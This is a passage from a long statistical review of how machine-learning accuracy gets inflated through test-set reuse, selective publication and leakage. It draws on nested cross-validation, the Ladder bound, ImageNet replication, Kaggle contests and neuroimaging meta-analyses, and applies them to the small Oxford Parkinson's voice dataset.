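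The bootstrap correction repeats only the final choice. If the team selected features on all the data before cross-validation, the saved predictions are already too accurate, and resampling them can't reveal this. The correction would probably also leave some bias in a search like the one by Yuan and colleagues, where the program uses earlier scores on the same people to create new candidates. Nested cross-validation handles both cases because it repeats the whole selection without the people in the outer fold.

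### When nested cross-validation is unnecessary

A researcher who only wants to choose an algorithm may not need nested cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it with ordinary cross-validation on 115 datasets. They used each method to pick an algorithm from the same half of each dataset, then measured how well the picks did on the other half.

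When choosing among three strong algorithms, the two methods picked the same one 71% of the time. With 12 algorithms, they agreed 62% of the time, compared with 8% expected by chance. Where they disagreed, the difference in accuracy was usually too small to matter in practice. If every algorithm's score is too high by about the same amount, the best algorithm still ranks first.

Wainer and Cawley judged whether a difference mattered by comparing it with the typical gap between the nested estimate and the accuracy on the other half of the data. This gap tends to be larger on small datasets, so larger losses count as irrelevant there. The two methods also agreed more often on datasets with at least 2,000 examples (80% for three algorithms and 71% for 12). The results therefore give weaker support for skipping the nested procedure on a dataset of 31 people.

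Each algorithm in the study had at most three settings. Wainer and Cawley are less confident about comparisons between algorithms with very different numbers of settings. Even in their data, gradient boosting, which had the most settings, ranked first on average by ordinary cross-validation but third by nested cross-validation.

They limit their advice to practitioners who need a good model for one problem, not to scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another, and they agree that the ordinary score overestimates accuracy. Papers on the Oxford dataset usually present an accuracy figure as their main result, so they need nested cross-validation or a similar correction.

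### Testing whether one model beats another

Many papers also claim that their model is significantly better than its competitors. Nested cross-validation doesn't make such a claim valid, because the training sets of the outer folds still overlap. Zeng and colleagues found that 97% of the studies they reviewed had ignored this dependence between folds, and they admit to the same mistake in three of their own earlier papers. The mistake was about as common in journals with strict statistics policies, and in studies that shared their data and code, as elsewhere.

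Let σ² be the variance of the difference between two models' scores in a single fold, and ρ the correlation between the differences in any two folds. The average difference over K folds has the variance on the left, but an ordinary t-test estimates it, on average, as the value on the right:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{K}(1-\rho)$$

With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times the estimate. If the differences are normally distributed, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% finds a difference between equally good models about 15% of the time. Repeating the ten-fold cross-validation 30 times gives 300 differences. If the correlation between them is also 0.1, the true variance is 34 times the estimate and the false positive rate is about 74%. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, the rate was 77% with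 30 repetitions and approached 100% as they added more repetitions.

Runs with different random seeds can lead to a similar mistake. Yuan and colleagues compared their optimiser with the others by pairing the 20 runs by seed, and reported a p-value of 0.007 for one comparison on the Oxford data. All 20 runs used the same 31 people, so the p-value is evidence that one optimiser reliably reaches higher scores on those people, but not that its models would do better on anyone else.

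A valid test must account for the correlation between folds, but a single round of cross-validation does not give enough information to estimate it. The most common correction assumes that the correlation equals the share of data in each test fold, which is 0.1 for ten folds. Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the dataset into two random halves, cross-validating both models separately in each half, and repeating this with new splits. The two halves share no examples, so their results are independent, and the researcher can estimate both the variance and the correlation. The method kept the false positive rate near or below 5% in simulations with 100 to 2,000 examples. In the Oxford dataset, each half would have 15 or 16 people, about four of them healthy.

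## How one study's results shape the next

A team can keep each person's recordings in the same fold, run nested cross-validation correctly and still report a score that is too high if it chose its features and algorithms after reading which ones had scored well on the same people. Nested cross-validation cannot correct for that choice because the team made it beforehand, so it is not repeated within each training fold.

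Suppose ten teams each test a different set of features on the 31 people in the Oxford dataset. All ten validate properly, and each model has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best model gets about 28 people right, or 90%. An eleventh team adopts the winning features and runs its own nested cross-validation. Because the features and people are the same, it will probably score about 90% again, and readers may take this as independent confirmation. If the team then adjusts the algorithm and publishes 93%, the twelfth team will start from that model.

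In adaptive reuse, earlier results on the test data influence what researchers try next. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes a 1973 warning that a long series of refinements guided by test results amounts to "training on the testing data", and that researchers often don't notice until they obtain new samples. Ma and colleagues probably reused the Oxford dataset in this way when they weighted its features much as Polat had.

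Teams that reuse a small dataset are together running one long search on data from the same few people. Each paper reports at most its own attempts, so nobody can count them all. Statisticians have long had ways to correct for running many tests within one study. *Data Gluttony* (2025) looks at the risk of running them across studies, and treats the analyses of a dataset as a portfolio that someone has to manage.

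### Models fixed in advance and models that follow earlier scores

The figure of 96% for the best of 100 models on 31 people applies to models fixed in advance. For such models, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on the leaderboards of machine learning contests, give a standard limit on the chance that any of k scores on n test examples misses the true accuracy by more than ε:

$$P(\text{some error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

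The number of models has little effect here because the exponential term shrinks so fast. ε has to grow by only about a quarter to keep the chance at 5% when the number of models rises from 100 to 10,000.

In adaptive reuse, each new model can depend on all the earlier models and their scores. The limit then has to cover every model that a team might have tested if the earlier scores had been different. A score on 31 people has 32 possible values, so ten published scores have 32¹⁰ possible combinations, about a million billion, and each could lead to a different eleventh model. Replacing k with (n+1)ᵏ in the formula makes ε grow roughly with the square root of k instead of the square root of log k.

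This is a worst case, because real researchers don't respond differently to every possible set of scores, but it can happen. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) cite the known result that k adaptively chosen scores on n examples allow a bias of order √(k/n) in any problem with two classes, such as telling patients from healthy people. They prove that the possible bias is smaller when there are more classes.

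### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the problem with an analyst who knows nothing about the test cases except the scores. A slightly stronger version of their procedure works as follows on 31 people:

1. Guess each person's diagnosis by tossing a coin, and obtain the score of the whole list of guesses.
2. If the list gets fewer than half of the people right, reverse every guess in it. A list with 13 people right becomes a list with 18 right.
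3. Repeat this with new coin tosses until there are 31 lists.
4. For each person, take the majority vote of the 31 lists.

A random list typically scores a few points above or below 50%. After the reversals, every list scores above 50%, and the average list gets 57% of the 31 people right. Each list therefore has a 57% chance of being right about any one person, independently of the other lists. A majority of 31 such votes is right about 79% of the time, so the final list gets 24 or 25 people right.

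For a person outside the test data, every guess is still a coin toss, whether or not the analyst reversed it, so the true accuracy of the majority vote is 50%.

With k lists and n people, the expected score is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With as many lists as people, this gives 79% for a dataset of any size. Twice as many lists give 87%, and four times as many give 94%. Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which wastes half of the information and gives about 71% with as many lists as people.

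An analyst who only picks the best of the random lists, without combining them, gains much less on a large dataset:

| People | Random lists | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 68% | 79% | 50% |
| 310 | 310 | 58% | 79% | 50% |
| 3,100 | 3,100 | 53% | 79% | 50% |

On 31 people, picking the best list already raises the score by 18 points, so adaptive reuse adds less to the inflation. But 31 scores are enough to reach 79%, and researchers have probably published far more than that on the Oxford dataset.

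The analyst never looks at a voice recording or a diagnosis. The 31 diagnoses contain at most 31 bits of information, and a single score out of 31 can provide up to five. Rounding the scores slightly doesn't prevent this, because Blum and Hardt's result holds even if each published score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for a test with 4,000 examples. Nobody needs this method to find the diagnoses in the Oxford file, because they are public. But a team that follows published scores could still fit its model to these 31 people, even if it never uses the diagnoses in its own design work.

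The last step also resembles a legitimate method. Researchers often combine several models by a vote, which can improve predictions for new people. But if they choose the models by their scores on the test people, they are doing roughly what the analyst does with the coin tosses.

Honest researchers would rarely inflate scores as much as this procedure does. Their models have to predict diagnoses from voice measurements, so the researchers can't reverse individual guesses at will. They also change their methods for many reasons other than past scores. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real contest on photo quality, whose public leaderboard was based on 3,600 examples, and found little overfitting.

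### Choosing the data, the measure and the competitors

Teams also choose which datasets to report, how to measure performance and which existing methods to compare with their own, and they can base all of these choices on the scores. Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, showed how much a team can improve its reported results this way, using an idea of their own that had not worked.

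Their method predicted a patient's disease status or outcome from gene activity. It used a database of genes that act together, assuming that the activity of such genes is more closely correlated. They tried it in 12 settings, combining three ways of selecting genes with four numbers of genes. While developing the method, they had also thought of ten variants, such as leaving out genes that belong to no known group. They scored everything by five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times, and selected the genes anew in each training part, so each individual score was fair.

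On the smallest of the four datasets, which had 22 patients, the original method's error ranged from 15.9% to 27.4%, depending on the setting. Picking the best setting and then the best variant lowered the error to 12.9%. The researchers then took the setting and variant that had worked best on each of the other three datasets and applied each pair to the same 22 patients.

| Dataset | Patients | Error with choices made on this dataset | Error with choices made on the other datasets |
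|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 22 | 12.9% | 18.0% to 27.4% |
| Leukaemia | 72 | 2.5% | 2.9% to 7.9% |
| Prostate cancer | 102 | 7.8% | 11.5% to 15.2% |
| Breast cancer | 286 | 34.2% | 34.5% to 38.4% |

Settings chosen on other datasets did worse every time, by an average of almost ten points on the 22 patients, about six on the prostate data and about two on the other two datasets. Some of this gap may be real, since different cancers could need different settings, but no variant was consistently the best. *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis* found a similar pattern for methods that sort bacteria into clusters. The drop in quality on validation data was largest with 100 samples and smallest with 4,000, though it did not shrink steadily in between.

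The choice of competitor mattered even more. On the 22-patient dataset, the tuned method beat one closely related method by 1.7 points and a support vector machine by 26.9 points. A paper that reported only this dataset and the weaker competitors would have appeared to show a major advance. On the 72-patient leukaemia dataset, one standard method did slightly better than the tuned one.

Jelizarow and colleagues also explain why cross-validation can rarely correct for all this. A team could repeat the choice among the 12 settings inside each training part, but it develops the variants over months, often after discussions at conferences. By the end, the researchers may have forgotten some of the ideas they rejected at the start, and they can't write a program to repeat choices they no longer remember.

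Researchers who have no method of their own to promote face many of the same choices. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients on 18 datasets. They varied four decisions, all of which a researcher could defend:

| Decision | Options |
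|---|---|
| Datasets: all 18, or about half of them, such as those with more patients | 9 |
| Measure of performance | 2 |
| Treatment of results that are missing because a method failed to run | 4 |
| Way of combining results across datasets, such as the mean or the median | 4 |

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, each with its own ranking. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others reached second place. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, still reached third. Ten methods came last or joint last at least once.

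No honest researcher would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated someone who makes the four decisions one at a time, each time keeping the option that favours a particular method. This gave eight methods their best possible rank across all combinations and brought three more within one place of it. All but two methods needed at most two changes to the original study's design.

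The choice of performance measure and datasets affected the rankings most, and rankings based on fewer datasets varied more. Nießl and colleagues note that ranks exaggerate the instability, because many of the methods performed almost equally well and a tiny difference could move a method several places. They don't question the conclusions of the original comparison. Still, their study used 18 datasets, while a typical paper on the Oxford dataset uses one or two.

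If authors make such choices in favour of their own methods, the methods should do worse when other people test them. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, compared authors' results for their own new methods with other researchers' results for the same methods. Most of the methods did worse in later studies by other researchers, according to Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*. Sauer adds that this may also be because the later researchers were less skilled with the methods or applied them to data that the inventors never had in mind.

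### Selective publication

A new method usually has to beat existing ones on a benchmark before anyone takes an interest in it, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the "iron rule" of machine learning. When a team's model falls short, the low score often goes unreported. Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, describes the effect in biomedical research generally: published results look more satisfactory than the truth.

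Publishing only high scores inflates the published results even if no team has read any other team's paper. If many teams test models with a true accuracy of 80%, their errors are independent, and only those that score above 85% publish, then every published score is more than five percentage points too high.

| Test people | Share of teams that publish | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 23% | 89% |
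| 310 | about 1% | 86% |
| 3,100 | practically none | – |

With data from 31 people, almost a quarter of the teams score high enough to publish by luck, and their published scores are nine points too high on average, whereas with 3,100 people a team has to build a better model to publish. Selective publication therefore distorts results most on small datasets, where scores vary most by chance. Small datasets also take the least effort to try and are the easiest to abandon, so more failed attempts on them probably go unreported.

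On a shared benchmark, each published record raises the score that the next study has to beat. Suppose 100 teams test equally good models on the same 31 people, one after another, and each team publishes only if it beats the record. On average, about four papers will appear, each reporting a higher score than the one before, and the last score will be about 96%. The papers will seem to show steady progress, even though no model is better than another. A reader who corrected the final score for being the best of four attempts would subtract about 7 points, but the score is actually about 16 points too high.

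Selective publication and adaptive reuse also reinforce each other. Later teams can build only on the methods they read about, which are the ones that happened to score well on the people in the dataset. They keep reusing feature sets that did well by chance and never retry those that did badly by chance.

### What shared data makes easier

Shared benchmarks may be better than having every team collect its own data, because then nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better method or from easier cases. *Datasets* points out that even a very careful attempt to recreate two image benchmarks produced test sets on which all the models scored lower. When researchers compare models on the same data, the effect of an unusually easy sample largely cancels out. The chapter adds that models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones.

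Shared data also lets outsiders find mistakes. Sakar and Kursun could retest the four measures from the 2009 paper by leaving out whole individuals, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues could shuffle the diagnoses, only because the Oxford file was public.

These advantages matter most when researchers want to know which algorithm is better. Most papers on the Oxford dataset instead report an accuracy for diagnosing Parkinson's disease, and doctors can't use scores that are too high for every model. Comparisons between algorithms are also fair only if all the teams validate in the same way, and on this dataset they have not. Rerunning a published model on the same 31 people can expose leakage or a programming error, but it can't show that a score was lucky, because it will produce the same score again.

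*Datasets* also gives a reason why selective publication could protect a benchmark. If teams publish only clear improvements, later teams learn little from the many scores in between, so they have less to adapt to. Blum and Hardt's proposed leaderboard uses the same idea, which they suggest may explain why overfitting is sometimes mild in practice. The protection works only if the improvements are larger than chance would produce. Ma and colleagues list five new records after 2009, and two of them beat the previous record by less than half a percentage point, which is less than one recording out of 195. Several teams also published scores below the record, which gave later teams more to adapt to.

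## How much repeated use has inflated scores in practice

Blum and Hardt's coin-tossing analyst is an extreme case, so the inflation caused by real researchers' habits has to be measured. The most direct method is to score models developed on a heavily used test set on new examples of the same kind. Several teams have done this for large image collections and online contests. For small medical datasets, most of the evidence is indirect and comes from comparing published studies of different sizes.

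### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs sorted by subject into 10 and 1,000 classes, respectively. By 2019, researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, and many had tuned their models directly on the test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that supplied the original images, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to the image site Flickr in about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed.

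Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ranking hardly changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
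| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error rates on the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts. D and D′ stand for the populations of images behind the two sets:

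$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Three things can contribute to the drop in scores on the new images: models may have adapted to the old test images, the new images may come from a harder population, and the new sample may differ by chance. Chance can't explain the drop, since 10,000 images give a 95% margin of error of about one point.

Separating the first two parts requires comparing a series of models. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images. If adaptation had caused the drop, they should have lost more accuracy than the early ones, and gains on the old images should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.69 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 72.7 percentage points, so an improvement from 90% to 95% on the old images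 corresponded to an improvement from about 79% to 88% on the new ones.

This slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that scores 98% has little room to gain on the old images. Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model that allows for this. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them through the normal curve. The two accuracies then satisfy

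$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + v$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If the new images are harder by the same amount for every classifier and vary equally in difficulty, u is 1. The published accuracies fit this well. The seven CIFAR-10 models in the main results each lose between 0.42 and 0.47 on this scale. The best model and the weakest both lose 0.45, although one dropped by 2.9 points of accuracy and the other by 12.5. The better models have no real advantage on the new images, but they show no sign of extra overfitting either.

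The experiment can't rule out a form of adaptation that raised every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a proper test would need new images from exactly the same population as the old ones.

Recht et al. (2019) showed how sensitive accuracy is to the choice of images. They built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, all with correctly labeled images. The sets differed in the average share of workers who agreed that a photograph belonged to its class. In the set used for the main result, that share was 73%, close to the 71% measured for the original images, and accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on the set with an average share of 85%, and it rose by 2.1 points on the set with 93%.

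*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that the old and new images had been poorly matched. Recht and colleagues had estimated the share of workers who would accept each photograph's label by asking as few as ten of them. With so few workers, some unclear photographs get a high share by luck, and selecting photographs by their share favours the lucky ones, just as selecting models by their scores does. The new images were therefore harder than they seemed. After new measurements and a correction for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Some of that remainder may have another cause, since work cited by Anzaku (2024) in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* suggests that the two sets differ in how many photographs fit more than one label.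 Ten years of reuse can thus account for at most a few points on ImageNet, and possibly for none.

### Public and final scores in 120 contests

Anyone who rebuilds a test set may change it by accident. Kaggle contests avoid this problem because the organisers usually split one test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which belong to which part. They see their public score immediately and can adjust their models to it, but they see their private score only after the contest ends. Apart from chance, any difference between the two scores therefore comes from adaptive reuse.

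*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average public score was within two points of the average private score, and it was lower about as often as it was higher. The contest with the most submissions (35,247) had almost 250,000 examples in each of its public and private test sets, and its two scores were nearly identical.

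Adaptation should matter most for the leading submissions, so the team also looked at the top 10% by public score. In one large contest to predict insurance purchases, the public accuracy of these submissions was about one point too high. In another, on speech recognition, it was too low by a similar amount.

A finer test did find traces of adaptation. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a random split of the test examples would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than this calculation predicted. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which nobody could yet have adapted to the public score. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and similar submissions tend to have similar gaps.

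Five of the accuracy contests had much larger gaps. One had not split its data properly at random. The other four had small test sets:

- One had about 4,000 test examples, but they were recordings of brain activity from only seven people.
- One had a public part with 90 examples.
- Two had private parts with 209 and 100 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as cases of adaptive overfitting. Small test sets make both scores noisy, and the gaps narrowed among the very best submissions. An unlucky split can also shift the scores of all submissions in a contest in the same direction, since the same examples are hard for most models. Still, the average public score was the higher one in all four contests, which would happen by chance alone only one time in sixteen.

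The contests they set aside most resemble the Oxford dataset, especially the one with thousands of rows from seven people. Their reassuring conclusion applies to test sets with thousands of independent examples, and they suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

### Why large benchmarks held up

ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. For a model with the average accuracy of 75.6%, the standard error is 0.19 points, so a one-point error is more than five standard errors. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated that researchers could test 257,397 models fixed in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy.

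The similarity of the models helped too. Among 66 ImageNet models, Mania and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Accounting for this similarity roughly quadrupled the number of models that researchers could safely test. Models also stayed similar in large automated searches over settings and network designs for CIFAR-10.

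A third protection is the number of classes. Feldman and colleagues proved that, with m classes and n test examples, k scores can produce a bias of at most about

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n}{nm}},\;\frac{k\ln n}{n}\right\}$$

if the analyst starts with no knowledge of the labels. When the first term is the larger, an analyst needs m/2 times as many scores to reach the same bias as with two classes. With two classes, finding out that a guess is wrong also reveals the right answer. With 1,000 classes, it leaves 999 possibilities.

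Analysts usually have some knowledge of the labels, so the team also attacked ImageNet using a good existing model. The attack focused on the images the model was least certain about and chose only among the classes it rated most likely. With 5,000 scores, the best version raised measured accuracy by about 3 points without making the model any better. On a two-class test of the same size, the coin-tossing analyst could gain about 10 points with the same number of scores.

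The Oxford dataset has two classes and 31 people. Of these protections, it probably has only the similarity of its models.

### Published accuracy falls as studies grow

A model that learns from more people should get better, or at least no worse. In published research on brain disorders, accuracy tends to fall as the number of people rises. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, list the studies behind several of these comparisons, all of which tried to tell patients from healthy people using brain scans. Grouping their lists by size gives these average accuracies, with the number of studies in brackets:

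| Condition | Fewer than 50 people | 50 to 199 people | 200 people or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 93.5% (10) | 90.2% (13) | 83.8% (8) |
| Autism | 88.9% (9) | 87.3% (4) | 82.0% (4) |
| Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder | 80.0% (5) | 83.5% (6) | 68.6% (9) |

Three of the ten smallest Alzheimer's studies reported 100% accuracy. Other reviews also found that smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reported correlations between sample size and accuracy of −0.41 for studies of established schizophrenia and −0.59 for studies of a first psychotic episode, after excluding one outlier.

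Large studies may also report lower accuracy because they often recruit at several hospitals, with different scanners and more varied patients, which can make the task harder. To rule this out, *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* drew samples of different sizes from a single large dataset and used the same method on all of them. The smaller samples were still more likely to give badly wrong accuracies. Varying the training and test data separately showed that small test sets were the main reason. These errors can make accuracy look too high or too low, so they explain the lower average accuracy of large studies only if researchers publish high scores more often than low ones.

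Letting test data influence feature selection may also inflate scores. Barnett, Onete and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Machine Learning Meta-regression*, examined 77 models from 41 studies that predicted diseases from people's genes. In 44% of the studies, the researchers had let test data influence feature selection, usually by searching the whole dataset for relevant genetic variants before splitting it. After adjustment for other differences, this was associated with an AUC 0.16 to 0.18 higher, enough to make a weak model look clinically useful.

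Barnett and colleagues also counted how many hyperparameters each study had tuned. Among models with none, the estimated AUC rises by 0.014 for every 1,000 additional people in the training data, as it should. Among models with 6.6 tuned hyperparameters, one standard deviation above the mean, it falls by 0.029 per 1,000. Real improvement from tuning would not explain why heavily tuned models do worse with more data. They suspect that test data leaked into the tuning, even in studies whose descriptions looked correct. Their analysis can't separate leakage from real improvement, and it compares models for different diseases, some of which are easier to predict than others.

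Selective reporting can also be seen in published results. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* compared the AUCs in published abstracts with a smooth distribution and concluded that some were too high because researchers had kept adjusting their analyses until the result looked good.

### Error bars in brain imaging

In *Cross-validation failure* (2017), Gaël Varoquaux measured how far cross-validated scores can be from a model's true accuracy. He collected 642 brain-imaging studies that used predictive models and found that the median study had 89 samples. With 100 independent samples and a true accuracy of 75%, nine scores in ten fall within about 7 percentage points of that figure. On real brain images, the range was at least 10 points in each direction, partly because scans from the same person or session are not independent.

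He also looked at a Kaggle contest on diagnosing schizophrenia from brain scans of 144 people. Contestants trained on 86 of them, the public score came from 30 others, and the final score came from the remaining 28. The two scores typically differed by up to 15 points. If their chance errors were independent and equally large, a single score was probably off by up to about 11 points. Among these studies, this contest is the closest counterpart to a small medical benchmark with a private test set. But with groups of 30 and 28 people, chance alone can easily produce differences of 15 points, so the result is weak evidence for or against adaptation.

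Another experiment by Varoquaux isolates the effect of selection within one study. He used brain scans recorded in 12 sessions while one person looked at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the labels "face" and "place" in every second session, so that no method could truly do better than 50%. He then tried almost 50 standard combinations of algorithm, feature selection and image smoothing, all with cross-validation.

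| Sessions used | Highest score by any combination |
|---|---|
| 12 | 52% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 4 | 71% |

A researcher with four sessions could therefore have used ordinary methods and reported 71% for scans that contained no usable information about the labels. Some of that excess may come from changes between sessions, such as the person's attention drifting.

Errors of this size also make it hard to recognise progress. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review of research and contests in the field, found that many new models improve on older ones by less than the evaluation error.

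### A model of published accuracy

Saidi and colleagues tried to work backwards from inflated published scores to the accuracy that models in a field really achieve. They start with the accuracy that a team obtains from n people, whether or not the team publishes it:

$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n$$

A is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. Since α and β are both negative, the second term is a penalty for small samples that shrinks as n grows. The first two terms together form the true learning curve.

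The third term, w, is a normally distributed error with mean ζ/√n and standard deviation c/√n. The constant c sets the size of chance errors, and ζ sets the average inflation from overfitting to the test data. Overfitting here includes both repeated tuning on the same test data and leakage.

Publication bias enters separately. A team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold γ, which may depend on n. The average published accuracy is then

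$$A + \alpha n^{\beta} + \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt n} + \frac{c}{\sqrt n}\,\psi(n), \qquad \psi(n)=\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and z is the distance from the average unpublished-or-published score to the threshold, in standard deviations. The factor ψ states how many standard deviations the scores above the threshold lie above the average of all scores.

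One of the team's simulated examples uses A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.50. With a fixed publication threshold of 80%, chosen here for simplicity, the formula gives these rounded figures:

| People | True accuracy | Added by overfitting | Added by selective publication | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 68.7% | 8.2 points | 9.4 points | 86.3% |
| 300 | 76.4% | 2.6 points | 3.0 points | 82.0% |
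| 1,000 | 77.3% | 1.4 points | 2.1 points | 80.9% |

Models improve by almost nine points as the studies grow, while the published accuracy falls by more than five.

The team estimates the constants from real publications by searching for values that reproduce both the average and the spread of published accuracies at each sample size. The real threshold is unknown, so they use the lowest accuracy published at neighbouring sample sizes. They tested the method on scores generated from the formula itself and then on a more realistic simulation. There, 20 simulated teams selected features on all their data before splitting it and reported only scores above a threshold. The estimated learning curve stayed close to the true one in both tests.

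They then applied it to published studies and compared three of the estimated limits with later, larger studies that had not gone into the estimates:

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit A | 95% interval | Accuracy in a large study | Sample size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.91 | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.80 | 1,100 |
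| Autism | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.75 | 1,026 |

For attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, the estimated limit was 59%, with an interval that extended down to 50%, the level expected from guessing. The nine larger studies in the list had reported an average of 68.6%. For Alzheimer's disease diagnosed from speech, the limit was 79%.

The results for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia agree only loosely with the large studies. A is supposed to be the accuracy that models approach with unlimited data, yet the accuracies in both large studies were higher. Those accuracies fall within the intervals, but the intervals are 11 and 12 points wide.

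For autism, the estimate was 12 points higher than the large study's result, and even the lower end of the interval was 5 points higher. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's model could still improve, but it is more likely that the correction left much of the inflation in place. Their second estimate for autism, from a different collection of studies that used several kinds of data, was only 0.72 (interval 0.65 to 0.77).

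One reason may be that only four of the 17 autism studies had 200 people or more, and two of those reported 90% and 91%, so there is little data to pull the curve down at large sample sizes. The model also assumes that overfitting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but some kinds of leakage don't shrink as studies get larger. A feature that reveals the diagnosis, perhaps because doctors recorded it afterwards, inflates accuracy in a study of any size, and the method counts that inflation as part of A. The team also discarded roughly the lowest tenth of the published accuracies as outliers, which can push the estimate up.

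The method needs more data than most fields can offer. The proof that it can recover the true curve assumes many published results at each sample size. The 31 Alzheimer's studies have 25 different sample sizes, and 20 occur only once, so the spread at those sizes can't be measured. Overfitting is also hard to tell from selective publication when both shrink as studies get larger. For real fields, Saidi and colleagues report the limits but not how much each cause contributed.

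### The autism imaging challenge

A contest with a blind final test provides a better check on the autism estimate. Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, gave contestants processed brain scans from a dataset of more than 2,000 people and asked them to predict who had autism. 146 contestants submitted algorithms. The organisers scored the algorithms at the end on people whose data the contestants had never seen, and later on people from an additional site.

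The ten best algorithms reached an AUC of about 0.80 on the unseen data and an AUC of 0.72 at the new site. If the algorithms' scores are normally distributed with equal spread in two groups of equal size, these values correspond to accuracies of about 72% and 66%. Both are far below the estimated limit of 87%, and the first is close to the large study's 75%.

Traut and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising as they trained the best algorithms on more people. In the published literature on autism, accuracy falls as samples grow, which suggests that the decline comes at least partly from how researchers obtain and select scores. The organisers warn that even contestants with a strong incentive to generalise can produce models that do well in cross-validation on the available data but fail on new people.

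The drop from 0.80 to 0.72 probably reflects differences in scanners and participants between the sites. Reuse can't explain it, because the contestants had never seen either group. In other studies too, a model can lose eight points of AUC at a new hospital even when its original score wasn't inflated. *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages* reports that scores for autism classifiers range from 60% to 90% depending on sample size, validation and the brain features used.

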